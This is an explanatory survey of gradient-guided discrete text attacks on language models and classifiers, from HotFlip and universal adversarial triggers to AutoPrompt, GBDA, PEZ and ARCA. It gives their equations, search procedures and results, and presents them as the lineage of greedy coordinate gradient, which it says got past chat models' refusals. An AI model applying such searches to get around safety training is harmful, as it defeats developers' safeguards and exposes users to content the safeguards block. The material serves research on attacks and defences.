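# Discrete prompt optimization before greedy coordinate gradient: from HotFlip to ARCA and PEZ

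## The problem of optimizing text one token at a time

Discrete prompt optimization is the automatic search for text that makes a language model give a chosen output. People usually reword prompts by hand until something works, but here a program changes the text one token (a small unit of text) at a time and keeps the changes that bring the model's output closer to the goal. The resulting text is often gibberish to a human reader. Researchers developed these methods between 2017 and 2023, at first to make text classifiers err, then to find out what language models know and to make them write particular sentences. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient, came at the end of that period. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to get past the refusals of chat models.

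### From text to numbers

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character, depending on the model, and the set of all tokens a model accepts is its vocabulary. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, while a model that works on characters has a much smaller one, little larger than an alphabet. Each token has a number, but the numbers are only labels, so tokens 1,000 and 1,001 may have nothing in common.

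The model therefore replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers, often several hundred of them) that represents the token inside the model. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, describe this step as a lookup in a table and extend it to mixtures of tokens:

$$e(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_j \, e(j)$$

V is the size of the vocabulary, e(j) is the embedding of token j, and π is a list of V weights. If π is a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else, the sum is that token's embedding. If π puts a weight of 0.5 on "cat" and 0.5 on "dog", the sum is the point halfway between their embeddings. The model can run on that point, but no word that someone could type has that embedding.

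A language model looks up a vector for each token, and everything it computes after that is arithmetic on vectors. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) treats a model that writes from left to right as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again.

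### Loss, gradient and access to the model

A search needs a way to compare two texts even when neither has succeeded yet. It uses a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the wanted one. Suppose the goal is a target string, a fixed piece of output text. The model assigns each token of the target a probability, given the input and the target tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole string, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that product. For a target of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the loss is about 4.6. If a change in the input raises the last probability to 0.4, the loss falls to about 3.2. The model may still write something else, but the search has made progress that a check for success would have missed.

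Jones and colleagues note that if the whole target string has a probability of at least 0.5 (a loss of about 0.7 or less), a model that always writes its most probable next token will write the target. In their experience, it often does so at much lower probabilities.

A forward pass runs the model on an input to get its output and the loss. A backward pass works back through the same calculation to get the gradient of the loss. For each number in the calculation, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose very slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights to adjust them. A prompt search keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, an approach that *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) adopted from work on images. One backward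 pass gives the gradient for all the input numbers at once.

Only someone who holds the weights can run a backward pass. This is usually called white-box access, though authors use the term with varying strictness. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses it to mean complete knowledge of the model, while *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) uses it to mean access to gradients. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) is stricter and separates methods that need only the gradient, or only the embedding table, from those that need everything. In prompt search, white-box access means in practice that the searcher can read the weights and compute gradients. A customer who sees only a commercial chatbot's replies can do neither, and has to run the search on a model with public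 weights and then try the resulting prompt on the chatbot.

### Why small steps work on images and fail on text

An image reaches a model as numbers, one brightness value for each pixel and colour, and small changes to those numbers still give an image. The fast gradient sign method, an early way of making image classifiers err, needs one formula:

$$x^{*} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x c)$$

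Here c is the loss on the correct answer, ∇ₓc is its gradient with respect to the image x, sgn takes the sign of each gradient entry, and ε is a small step. Every value in the image moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For an image with 150,000 values on a scale from 0 to 1, gradient entries that average 0.001 in size, and a step of 0.01, each change raises the loss by only about 0.00001 on average. Together the changes raise it by about 1.5, and a person would hardly see a difference in the image. Images are technically discrete too, since a file usually stores 256 shades per colour, but the shades are so close together that rounding has almost no effect.

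Token embeddings do not lie close together. A small gradient step on an embedding changes the loss much as the gradient predicts, but the new vector belongs to no token, and rounding it to the nearest one will mostly give back the original token. A much larger step does reach a different token, but the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point, so its prediction may be worthless over that distance. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain et al., 2023) reports that a search that rounds after every step can get stuck when the neighbouring tokens are far away and the step size is badly tuned. It also reports that a search that adjusts the vectors freely and rounds only at the end loses much of its progress.

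The difficulty comes at least largely from the input being text. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that existing text searches mostly failed against a chat model, while small changes to an image easily succeeded against language models that also accept images.

Papernot and colleagues had already tried a way around the problem in 2016. They attacked a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, using a dictionary of 10,000 words and an embedding of 128 numbers for each word. Their program picked a word in the review, computed the gradient at that position and searched the dictionary for a word that lay in roughly the right direction, judging by the signs of the 128 differences between the two embeddings. It repeated this until the classification changed. Changing an average of about 9 words, in reviews of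 about 71 words, was enough to make the classifier wrong on all 2,000 reviews in its training set. However, the method ignored the size of the gradient's components, and nothing prevented the new words from changing what the review meant, in which case the new label may well have been right. Most later methods share its basic idea of using the gradient to choose only among real tokens.

### The size of the search

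The alternative to using the gradient is to try candidate texts, but there are far too many to try them all. Suppose the search can choose 20 tokens freely, as in the experiments of Zou and colleagues. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are 50,257^20 possible texts, or about 10^94.

A natural alternative is to start from some text and improve it with token swaps, each of which replaces the token at one position with another. A greedy search makes the best available swap, then repeats this on the new text until no swap helps. Finding the best swap with certainty requires running the model with every token of the vocabulary at every position. For a 20-token text and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that takes 1,005,140 forward passes. At a hundred passes a second, each swap would take almost three hours.

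For comparison, when Zou and colleagues compared search methods, each run lasted 500 steps, and the methods that test individual swaps got 512 trials per step. A complete search thus took 256,000 forward passes, about a quarter of the number needed for a single exhaustive round with GPT-2's vocabulary. With a character-level model, an exhaustive round would take only 14,000 passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols. Using gradients to reduce the number of passes therefore became more important as researchers moved to models with large vocabularies.

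Even an exhaustive round finds only the best single swap. Two swaps may help together even if each hurts alone, and with 20 positions there are about 480 billion ways to change two tokens at once. Madsen and colleagues object that HotFlip, which changes one token at a time, would miss combined effects such as a double negative. Beam search, which carries several partly changed texts forward at each step, reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

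The gradient from a single backward pass estimates the effect of every possible token swap, whereas measuring the effects directly takes one forward pass per swap. As already described, these estimates are unreliable because a swap is too large a change for a local measurement like the gradient to predict well. Much of the work between 2017 and 2023 dealt with bad estimates by checking them, averaging them, or taking smaller steps and mapping the results back to real tokens.

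### One problem, four design choices

The problem itself has a compact form, which Zou and colleagues write as

$$\min_{x_{\mathcal{I}} \,\in\, \{1,\dots,V\}^{|\mathcal{I}|}} \; \mathcal{L}(x)$$

The input x is a sequence of tokens, 𝓘 is the set of positions that the search may change, and 𝓛 is the loss. The search chooses a token for each position in 𝓘 to make the loss as small as possible. These positions can be the words of an existing sentence or a block of extra tokens before or after a user's text. To make a classifier err, the search may instead maximize the loss on the correct answer, which is the same as minimizing its negative.

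Methods differ in their loss, how they propose and test token swaps, and which position they change. The loss defines the goal of the search, and often only the loss has to change when the goal does. For example, Wallace and colleagues used the same search procedure on classifiers, question-answering systems and a text generator, changing only the loss. Wen and colleagues used a loss that measures how well a prompt matches a picture.

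To propose tokens, most of the methods rank the whole vocabulary using the gradient and shortlist the best few. GBDA (Guo and colleagues) and PEZ (Wen and colleagues) instead adjust a continuous representation of the text and derive tokens from it.

The search can then accept the top-ranked swap without checking it, or run the model once for each swap on the shortlist and keep the one with the best true loss. *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) checks each swap, which takes one extra forward pass for every token on the list. The search can go through the free positions in order, change all of them at once, or compare swaps across all positions and make the best one. This choice of position is where greedy coordinate gradient differs from AutoPrompt.

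### What the searches were for

HotFlip and GBDA were designed to fool classifiers. The changed text has to keep its meaning for a human reader, because otherwise the classifier's new prediction may be correct. This condition is hard to put into a formula. Guo and colleagues give the example of inserting the word "not", which can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence. Fooling a classifier is easier in another respect, because it has few possible outputs. The news classifier in the HotFlip experiments had only four categories.

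AutoPrompt was used to probe what a model knows. A model that fails to complete a sentence about some fact may not know the fact, or the prompt may just be badly worded. Shin and colleagues therefore treated any prompt's result as a lower bound on the model's knowledge and searched for prompts that would raise that bound. The added tokens could be nonsense as long as the same ones worked for every question of a given type. PEZ is loosely related, as it finds useful prompts for image generators, among other uses.

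The remaining purpose was to make a model produce a given text. Jones and colleagues saw this as a form of auditing, in which a developer looks for prompts that lead to unwanted output before releasing a model. Their method, ARCA, searches over the prompt and the output together. Zou and colleagues applied the same kind of search to models with safety training. The search is far harder than with a classifier, because a particular ten-token output is one of about 10^47 possibilities with GPT-2's vocabulary.

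The table lists the methods by the date of their first public version. BERT, RoBERTa and XLM are language models trained to fill in missing words. CLIP matches images with captions, and GPT-J is an open text generator similar to GPT-2. Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat are chat models with public weights.

| Method | Date | Model attacked or probed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues | December 2017 | Character-level news classifier, word-level sentiment classifier | Fooling classifiers |
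| Universal triggers, Wallace and colleagues | August 2019 | Sentiment, inference and reading-comprehension models; GPT-2 | Fooling classifiers and question-answering models, steering generated text |
| AutoPrompt, Shin and colleagues | October 2020 | BERT-base, RoBERTa-large | Probing knowledge |
| GBDA, Guo and colleagues | April 2021 | Classifiers built on GPT-2, XLM and BERT | Fooling classifiers |
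| PEZ, Wen and colleagues | February 2023 | CLIP, language models used for classification | Finding useful prompts |
| ARCA, Jones and colleagues | March 2023 | GPT-2 (762 million parameters), GPT-J (6 billion) | Auditing: finding prompts that yield a given output |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, Zou and colleagues | July 2023 | Vicuna-7B and 13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Making chat models produce text they would normally refuse to write |

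## Ranking token swaps with a single gradient: HotFlip

HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al., December 2017) uses one forward and one backward pass to estimate how much every possible token swap would change a model's loss. AutoPrompt, ARCA and greedy coordinate gradient later ranked tokens with the same estimate or a variant of it.

Earlier attacks on text classifiers also used gradients. Papernot and colleagues looked for a word whose embedding differed from the old one in the directions the gradient indicated, ignoring the size of the differences. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, used the size of the gradient to find the characters and words that most affected a classifier's decision, but took the edits themselves from other sources, such as typical phrases of another category or a collection of common misspellings. In one case they changed "film" to "flim"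 and showed that the signs of the gradient agreed with the change. They computed that gradient with respect to one-hot vectors, as HotFlip does, but didn't use it to search for replacements. HotFlip added a predicted change in loss for each swap, so that a program can compare all tokens at all positions on one scale.

### A swap as a direction

Take a text as a stack of one-hot vectors, one per position, and call the whole stack x and the model's loss J(x). To swap token a for token b at position i, add to x a vector v that has −1 at the entry for a, +1 at the entry for b, and 0 everywhere else. The 1 moves from a to b, and position i now holds the one-hot vector of the new token. The gradient gives an approximation of what this does to the loss:

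$$J(x+v) - J(x) \;\approx\; \nabla J(x)\cdot v \;=\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

The expression in the middle is the directional derivative, the rate at which the loss changes when x starts to move in the direction v. Since v has only two nonzero entries, the derivative reduces to a difference of two partial derivatives. HotFlip computes this difference for every position i and every token b and picks the largest, because the goal is to raise the loss on the correct answer. A search for a prompt that produces a target string would pick the most negative one.

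The partial derivatives exist because a model can also run on mixtures of tokens. Looking up a row in the embedding table is not an operation one can differentiate, but multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same embedding and does have a gradient, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i, the estimate becomes

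$$\big(e(b) - e(a)\big)\cdot g$$

HotFlip scores a token swap by taking the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the new embedding and the old one. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses HotFlip in this form to alter a model's written reasoning so that another model learns less from training on it.

Once the backward pass has produced the gradient g for each position, multiplying these gradients by the embedding table gives an estimate for every possible token swap. An exhaustive round would need a separate forward pass to test each one.

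The derivative for the old token is the same for all candidates at a position, so it doesn't affect their ranking there, but it does affect comparisons between positions. Suppose the derivatives for the new and old tokens are 5 and 4 at one position, and 3 and −1 at another. The estimated increases are 1 and 4, so the second swap is better even though its new token has the smaller derivative.

### A four-token example

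A small example shows how the estimate can go wrong. One position can hold any of four tokens, a, b, c and d, whose embeddings are single numbers: 0, 0.5, 1 and 3. The search tries to raise the score

$$S(x) = 1 + 2x - x^2$$

where x is the embedding of the current token. The slope of S at x is 2 − 2x. The position starts with token a, where the slope is 2, so the first-order estimate for each swap is twice the distance to the new token.

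| Swap from a to | Embedding | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| d | 3 | 6 | −3 |

The ranking puts d first, although d is the worst of the three. The prediction for b is nearly right, the one for c is twice too large, and the one for d has the wrong sign. For this score, the error is exactly the square of the distance (0.25, 1 and 9), so it grows faster than the predicted gain. The slope at a describes only the beginning of the path from a to d, where the score rises. The score peaks at x = 1, returns to its starting value at x = 2 and then keeps falling.

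Recomputing the gradient after the swap does not fix the mistake. At d the slope is −4, and the predicted changes for a, b and c are 12, 10 and 8. The true changes are 3, 3.75 and 4, so the predicted ranking is reversed. A search that always accepts the top-ranked swap would alternate between a and d forever.

No gradient could rank c, the best token, first in this example. If the slope is positive, the token with the largest embedding ranks first; if it is negative, the one with the smallest does, and c lies between them. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so many more tokens can rank first, but among tokens in the same favourable direction, the estimate still ranks the farthest one highest, even though it is least reliable there.

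The older rule of Papernot and colleagues does no better here, because all three alternatives lie in the positive direction from a and comparing signs cannot separate them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested a version of that rule in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* and rated its success rate as low. Their version picked positions at random and chose among only 500 frequent words, which may explain part of the result.

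Of the later methods, AutoPrompt checks such predictions by running the model, while ARCA averages gradients taken at several tokens.

### Insertions, deletions and longer searches

HotFlip can also insert and delete characters by treating each operation as a series of swaps. The character-level model in the experiments represents each word as a fixed number of slots, with a padding symbol in the unused ones. Changing "cat" to "chat" takes three swaps, replacing "a" with "h" in the second slot, "t" with "a" in the third, and padding with "t" in the fourth. The estimate for the insertion is the sum of the estimates for these swaps. A deletion works the same way, with the letters moving left.

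Long chains would rank too high because their estimates sum more terms. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide the sum by √(2N), where N is the number of swaps in the chain. This is the length of the vector v for the whole operation, since each swap contributes one −1 and one +1. An insertion that needs three swaps and has a summed estimate of 3 scores 3/√6 ≈ 1.22, so it ranks below a single swap with an estimate of 2, which scores 2/√2 ≈ 1.41.

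One change is often too few to fool a classifier. Trying every combination of r character swaps in a text of L characters, with an alphabet of |V| symbols, would take on the order of

$$\binom{L}{r}\,|V|^{r}$$

forward passes, which is hopeless for all but the smallest r. HotFlip uses beam search. At each step it keeps the b most promising partly changed texts, runs one forward and one backward pass on each, ranks all the possible next changes and again keeps the best b. The search ends when the classifier errs or when the text has r changes. The program ranks a sequence of changes by adding up the estimates, each taken at the text as it stood before that change:

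$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla J(x_{k-1})\cdot v_k$$

Here m is the number of changes so far, vₖ is the vector for the k-th change, x₀ is the original text and xₖ₋₁ is the text just before the k-th change. Errors in the estimates also add up. In the four-token example, going from a to d and back would give an unchanged text a score of 6 + 12 = 18. In their character-level experiments, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only one change per word, which rules out this loop. They also tried adding only the latest estimate to the true loss of the text before that change, and the success rate was almost identical.

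HotFlip's beam search needs O(br) forward and backward passes, where b is the beam width and r is the number of changes. A beam search that measures the true loss of every possible change needs O(brL|V|) forward passes, where L is the text length and |V| is the alphabet size. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70 symbols, a beam of 10 and 20 changes, HotFlip needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while the exhaustive version needs 2.8 million forward passes.

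There are ways to measure true effects with less computation. Yang and colleagues blank out each word in turn to find the few that matter most, then try 500 replacements for each of those. Changing five words this way in a film review of average length (326 words) takes about 2,800 forward passes. Their method had the highest success rate of the six they compared, which did not include HotFlip.

### How often the ranking is right

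To measure how much the shortcut weakens the attack, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared a beam search using gradient estimates with one using true losses. They ran both on 100 short texts, with an average of 44 characters and an alphabet of 80 symbols. Because the gradient search was less thorough, they gave it a beam width of 10, compared with 5 for the other. Both searches fooled the classifier on every text.

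| Changes needed | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| True losses: share of texts | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| True losses: time | 10.3 s | 70.2 s | 705 s |
| Gradient estimates: share of texts | 34% | 29% | 37% |
| Gradient estimates: time | 0.11 s | 0.93 s | 2.7 s |

The gradient search was roughly a hundred times faster for one change and about 260 times faster for three or more. For about a quarter of the texts, one change would have been enough, but the gradient search did not find it. On average, it needed one more change.

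In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) found a similar trade-off with a classifier that detects abusive comments. HotFlip with a beam of 10 needed an average of 4.5 swaps per comment. A variant that used the gradient only to discard weak candidates and ran the model on the rest needed 3.2, but took almost three times as long per comment. With a beam of 1, the average was 13.8 swaps, three times as many as with a beam of 5, but most of this difference came from the roughly 15% of comments that consist largely of repeated insults. On the others, the average was about 2.2 whatever the beam.

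*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) measures the gradient's accuracy more directly. The paper attacks dense retrievers, search systems that represent queries and passages as vectors and return the passages closest to the query. When the gradient's ranking of token swaps was compared with the true ranking, the best swap came first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. With a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, the size in the paper's own example, a random ranking would put the best swap in the top ten about 0.03% of the time. At least on these models, the gradient is much better for producing a shortlist than for choosing the final swap.

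Developers can also deliberately make the gradient misleading. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a sentiment classifier altered so that the gradient pointed to the first word of the input. HotFlip then typically wasted its first swap on that word. A single swap changed the original classifier's prediction for 31.7% of the texts, while on the altered classifier 31.4% needed two swaps. In another version the gradient pointed to stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of", and HotFlip tried to replace all of them before the words that mattered. A model that resists a gradient search may therefore still be easy to fool by other means.

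Researchers still use the estimate, usually with some safeguard. Cardoso and colleagues searched for texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Their program samples from the 512 top-ranked tokens and runs the model on the resulting texts before keeping any. In about half of the rounds, it takes replacements from the model's own predictions instead of using the gradient. They also found that the starting text strongly affected whether a search succeeded, as one would expect from a method that uses only the slope at its current position.

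### Fooling a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran their main experiment on AG News, a dataset of news items in four categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology), with 120,000 training and 7,600 test items. The classifier read the text character by character. HotFlip used a beam width of 10 and could change at most 10% of the characters. Each change also had to produce a word outside the vocabulary, usually a visible typo, which lowers the risk of turning one real word into another and changing the text's meaning.

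The attack succeeded on more than 90% of the items, even counting only cases in which the classifier was at least 90% confident in its wrong answer. It changed 5.28% of the characters on average at that threshold, and about 4.1% at a threshold of 50%. Among the successful texts, 30% had only one or two changes. In one item about a South African township, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the classifier's prediction from "world" at 57% confidence to "science and technology" at 95%.

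The same number of random changes fooled the classifier only 2.7% of the time. A beam search guided by random numbers instead of the gradient reached 6.2%. The gradient therefore accounted for nearly all of the success, despite its errors. An imperfect ranking is enough when many different changes would work and the search can make a dozen of them.

The typos work because a small change in spelling can greatly change the model's internal representation of a word. After "local" became "loral", the words with the closest representations were "moral" and "coral". Human readers mostly correct such errors without effort. Ebrahimi and colleagues had at least three people label each of 600 news items, half of which HotFlip had altered to make the classifier mislabel them. Participants' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones. The share of items that all three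 labelled correctly fell more, by about 8 percentage points, so the typos did cause some confusion.

HotFlip is fast enough to use during training. In adversarial training, a developer generates altered texts while the model learns and trains it to classify those correctly too. To save time, Ebrahimi and colleagues skipped the beam search and applied all the top-ranked swaps from a single backward pass at once, changing up to 20% of the characters. Training still took four to five times as long as usual. The attack's success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, compared with 93.59% for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The defence was partial, but the attack also needed more changes than before. The error rate on unaltered text also fell slightly, from 8.27% to 7.65%.

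Ranking changes by gradient helped less in machine translation, because the character-level translation system was so fragile. Random typos alone made its translations much worse, and 60% of HotFlip's successful adversarial texts contained a single change. Adding one letter to the German phrase for "my country" changed the translation to "Chile".

### Why swapping whole words worked less well

HotFlip succeeded much less often when it swapped words instead of characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested word swaps on a sentiment classifier trained on sentences from film reviews. To rule out swaps such as "good" for "bad", which change the meaning as well as the output, they accepted a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech. They also excluded stop words and other forms of the same word. Under these rules, one or two swaps changed the classifier's output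 for 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly. For 32 of the 41, at least four out of five people agreed that the sentiment had not changed.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the low number to the strict constraints, and the formula for the estimate suggests why the constraints had such a large effect. The predicted effect of a swap is the difference between two embeddings multiplied by the gradient, so requiring similar embeddings mostly leaves swaps with small effects. The choice of embeddings probably made this worse. In word2vec, a widely used set of general-purpose embeddings, "good" and "bad" are close together because they occur in similar sentences. The experiment therefore used embeddings trained further on the film reviews, in which words of opposite sentiment are farther apart. This removed bad swaps like "good" for "bad", but also most of the differences that a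 sentiment classifier responds to.

The attack's success rate rose to 22.1% under a looser rule, which let it replace one word with a misspelling that people could still read but that was missing from the classifier's vocabulary. The classifier therefore got no information from the original word. Adversarial training on such misspellings lowered the rate to 9.2%.

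## One trigger for every input: universal adversarial triggers

HotFlip runs a new search for every text it changes. In August 2019, Wallace and colleagues published a search that runs once and returns what they called a universal trigger, a short block of tokens to put in front of any input of a given kind, such as a film review. Anyone who has the trigger's text can use it without the model's weights or a search program.

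The idea came from work on images, where researchers had found single patterns of pixel changes that fool a classifier on most pictures. Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it to text in the 2019 conference paper *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, in parallel with Wallace and colleagues. The Behjati method moves the embedding of each added word along the gradient and then switches to the nearest real word, so it is related to the continuous methods GBDA and PEZ. Wallace and colleagues tried a similar rule but found that HotFlip's estimate reached good triggers faster.

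### A loss averaged over inputs

The search looks for the trigger with the lowest average loss over a whole dataset:

$$\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t))\big]$$

Here t_adv is the trigger, t is an input from the dataset 𝒯, f is the model, ỹ is the output the attacker wants, and 𝓛 is the loss for that output. 𝔼 is the average over inputs, which the program estimates from one batch at a time. The semicolon joins the trigger and the input, usually with the trigger in front. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) present *TROPT*, a software framework for discrete text search. They state the general problem with the same loss summed over inputs, and describe a line of work from HotFlip through universal triggers to greedy coordinate gradient.

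HotFlip requires a new word to resemble the one it replaces. A trigger leaves the input intact, so it also avoids this requirement, and the search can draw on almost the whole vocabulary. In the sentiment experiments, Wallace and colleagues excluded only sentiment words such as "amazing", because adding one to a negative review would prove little.

### How the search runs

The search starts with a trigger of a chosen length that repeats the word "the", or "a" for models that read word pieces or characters. The program puts this trigger in front of every text in a batch and runs the model forward and backward to get the gradient of the average loss at each trigger position. This gradient equals the average of the gradients for the individual texts, so averaging itself adds no approximation.

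The program then ranks the whole vocabulary at every position, using HotFlip's estimate with this averaged gradient. This takes a single matrix product, which required less computation than a forward pass for all the models in the experiments.

The k tokens with the best estimates at each position form that position's shortlist. The program searches the trigger from left to right. At the first position, it tests each shortlisted token by running the model on the batch, and keeps the b triggers with the lowest true loss, where b is the beam size. At each later position, it combines those b triggers with the k shortlisted tokens, tests all b × k results and keeps the best b. After the last position, it computes a new gradient and repeats the search until the trigger stops improving.

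For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues used a six-token trigger, a shortlist of 100 tokens per position and a beam size of 1. Each round tests 600 triggers, while trying every token at every position would mean testing 301,542.

The four-token example shows why the shortlist needs more than one token. Suppose the first input still has the score 1 + 2x − x², while a second input has the score 1 − x, which falls with every step away from token a. The goal is now to raise the average of the two scores.

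| Token | Embedding | Predicted change in average score | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| c | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| d | 3 | 1.5 | −3 |

The best shared token is b, although c is better for the first input and a for the second. The gradient still ranks the tokens by distance, with d first. A search that accepted the top-ranked token would choose d and lower the average by 3. Evaluating the top two tokens would reveal no improvement, while evaluating the top three would find b.

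Testing more candidates greatly improved a five-word trigger against a sentiment classifier. Wider beams made little or no difference for classifiers but helped substantially with reading comprehension, where Wallace and colleagues used a beam of 5. This is probably because the words in reading comprehension triggers depend more on one another, so the best choice at one position changes with the next. Wallace and colleagues kept all these settings small because they had limited computing power, and they expected larger ones to do better. The starting text mattered little. Random restarts ended at similar losses, which suggests that many different triggers work.

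When a model uses word pieces, the search can produce a trigger that the tokenizer would split differently if someone typed it. For example, the search might place the pieces "th" and "e" side by side, but the tokenizer may treat the typed word "the" as a single token. The program therefore turns the trigger back into text after each replacement and tokenizes it again. With triggers of three to six tokens, this rarely affected the search.

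### Sentiment and inference classifiers

The first target was a model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A trigger of three unrelated words, one of them an actor's surname, lowered its accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A different three-word trigger lowered its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers had a larger effect, with accuracy on positive reviews falling to 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

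Another version of the classifier used ELMo, a network that computes a word's embedding from its characters and its context. ELMo has no fixed table of word embeddings to rank, so the search chose characters instead of words. Adding four characters to the front of each review lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

Wallace and colleagues then turned to natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Their data came from SNLI, a large collection of such pairs. They added one word to the front of the hypothesis and tested the five best words for each correct label on three models.

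| Correct label | Accuracy without a trigger | Average drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89–91% | 89–90 |
| Neutral | 80–85% | 64–81 |
| Contradiction | 85–86% | 8–19 |

One of the models labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions when "nobody" was added before the hypothesis. The search had averaged gradients from only two of the three models, but accuracy on entailment pairs fell the most for the third, which used ELMo embeddings.

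However, the entailment result is weak evidence for the gradient search, because random words can do almost as well. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) compared Wallace and colleagues' method with the best of 256 random word sequences in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*. The best random three-word sequence lowered accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.36%. The gradient search helped much more on positive film reviews, where it lowered accuracy to 18.9%, compared with 49.2% for random words.

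The comparison also suggests that the gradient search missed better triggers. Its five-word trigger lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 10.7%, but its eight-word trigger lowered it only to 15.5%, even though a longer trigger could lower accuracy further.

Behjati and colleagues also found that searching clearly helped. On AG News, the four-category dataset from the HotFlip experiments, adding five random words lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 5%, while one well-chosen word lowered it from 93% to 50%. The word's position mattered a great deal, since one word at the end of the text only lowered accuracy to 89%. Two classifiers with other architectures also kept 88% to 89% of their accuracy after one word was added at the front. Three words lowered the accuracy of all three classifiers to between 25% and 29%, close to guessing.

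### Words that give the label away

The inference models were easy to fool because some words in SNLI occur mostly with one label. A model can learn to rely on such a word instead of comparing the two sentences. Wallace and colleagues measured these associations with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(word, class) = \log \frac{p(word, class)}{p(word)\,p(class)}$$

The fraction divides how often a word and a label occur together by how often they would do so by chance. Suppose a word appears in 1% of hypotheses and a third of all pairs are contradictions. By chance, about 0.33% of pairs would be contradictions containing the word. If the actual share is 0.9%, the fraction is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1.

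"Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in SNLI, and most of the other trigger words also ranked near the top for the label they produced. High PMI was enough to find effective attack words without any gradient search. Adding "no" lowered one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, and adding "tv" lowered it to 1.45%.

Few triggers could make a model predict entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because models predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot match the words of every premise. They did not test this explanation directly. Behjati and colleagues similarly suggest that technical words pushed news articles towards the science and technology category most easily because other categories seldom use those words.

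### Planting an answer in a paragraph

Reading-comprehension models answer a question by selecting a passage from a given paragraph. Wallace and colleagues placed a false answer, such as "new york" for questions that begin with "where", inside a trigger and searched for surrounding words that would make the model select it. The loss adds a term for the start of the answer and a term for its end. They counted the attack as a success only if the model returned exactly the planted answer.

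The search used BiDAF, a deliberately simple model, and 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about encyclopedia paragraphs. The table gives success rates on other questions, first for BiDAF and then for three models the search never used. These are the newer QANet and two versions of BiDAF with different word representations.

| Question | BiDAF, planted answer alone | BiDAF, full trigger | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
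|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | 28.6% | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

The triggers transferred to other models to some extent, but not all of their success there came from the search. On QANet, the date alone succeeded for 19.2% of "when" questions, and the words around it added less than two percentage points.

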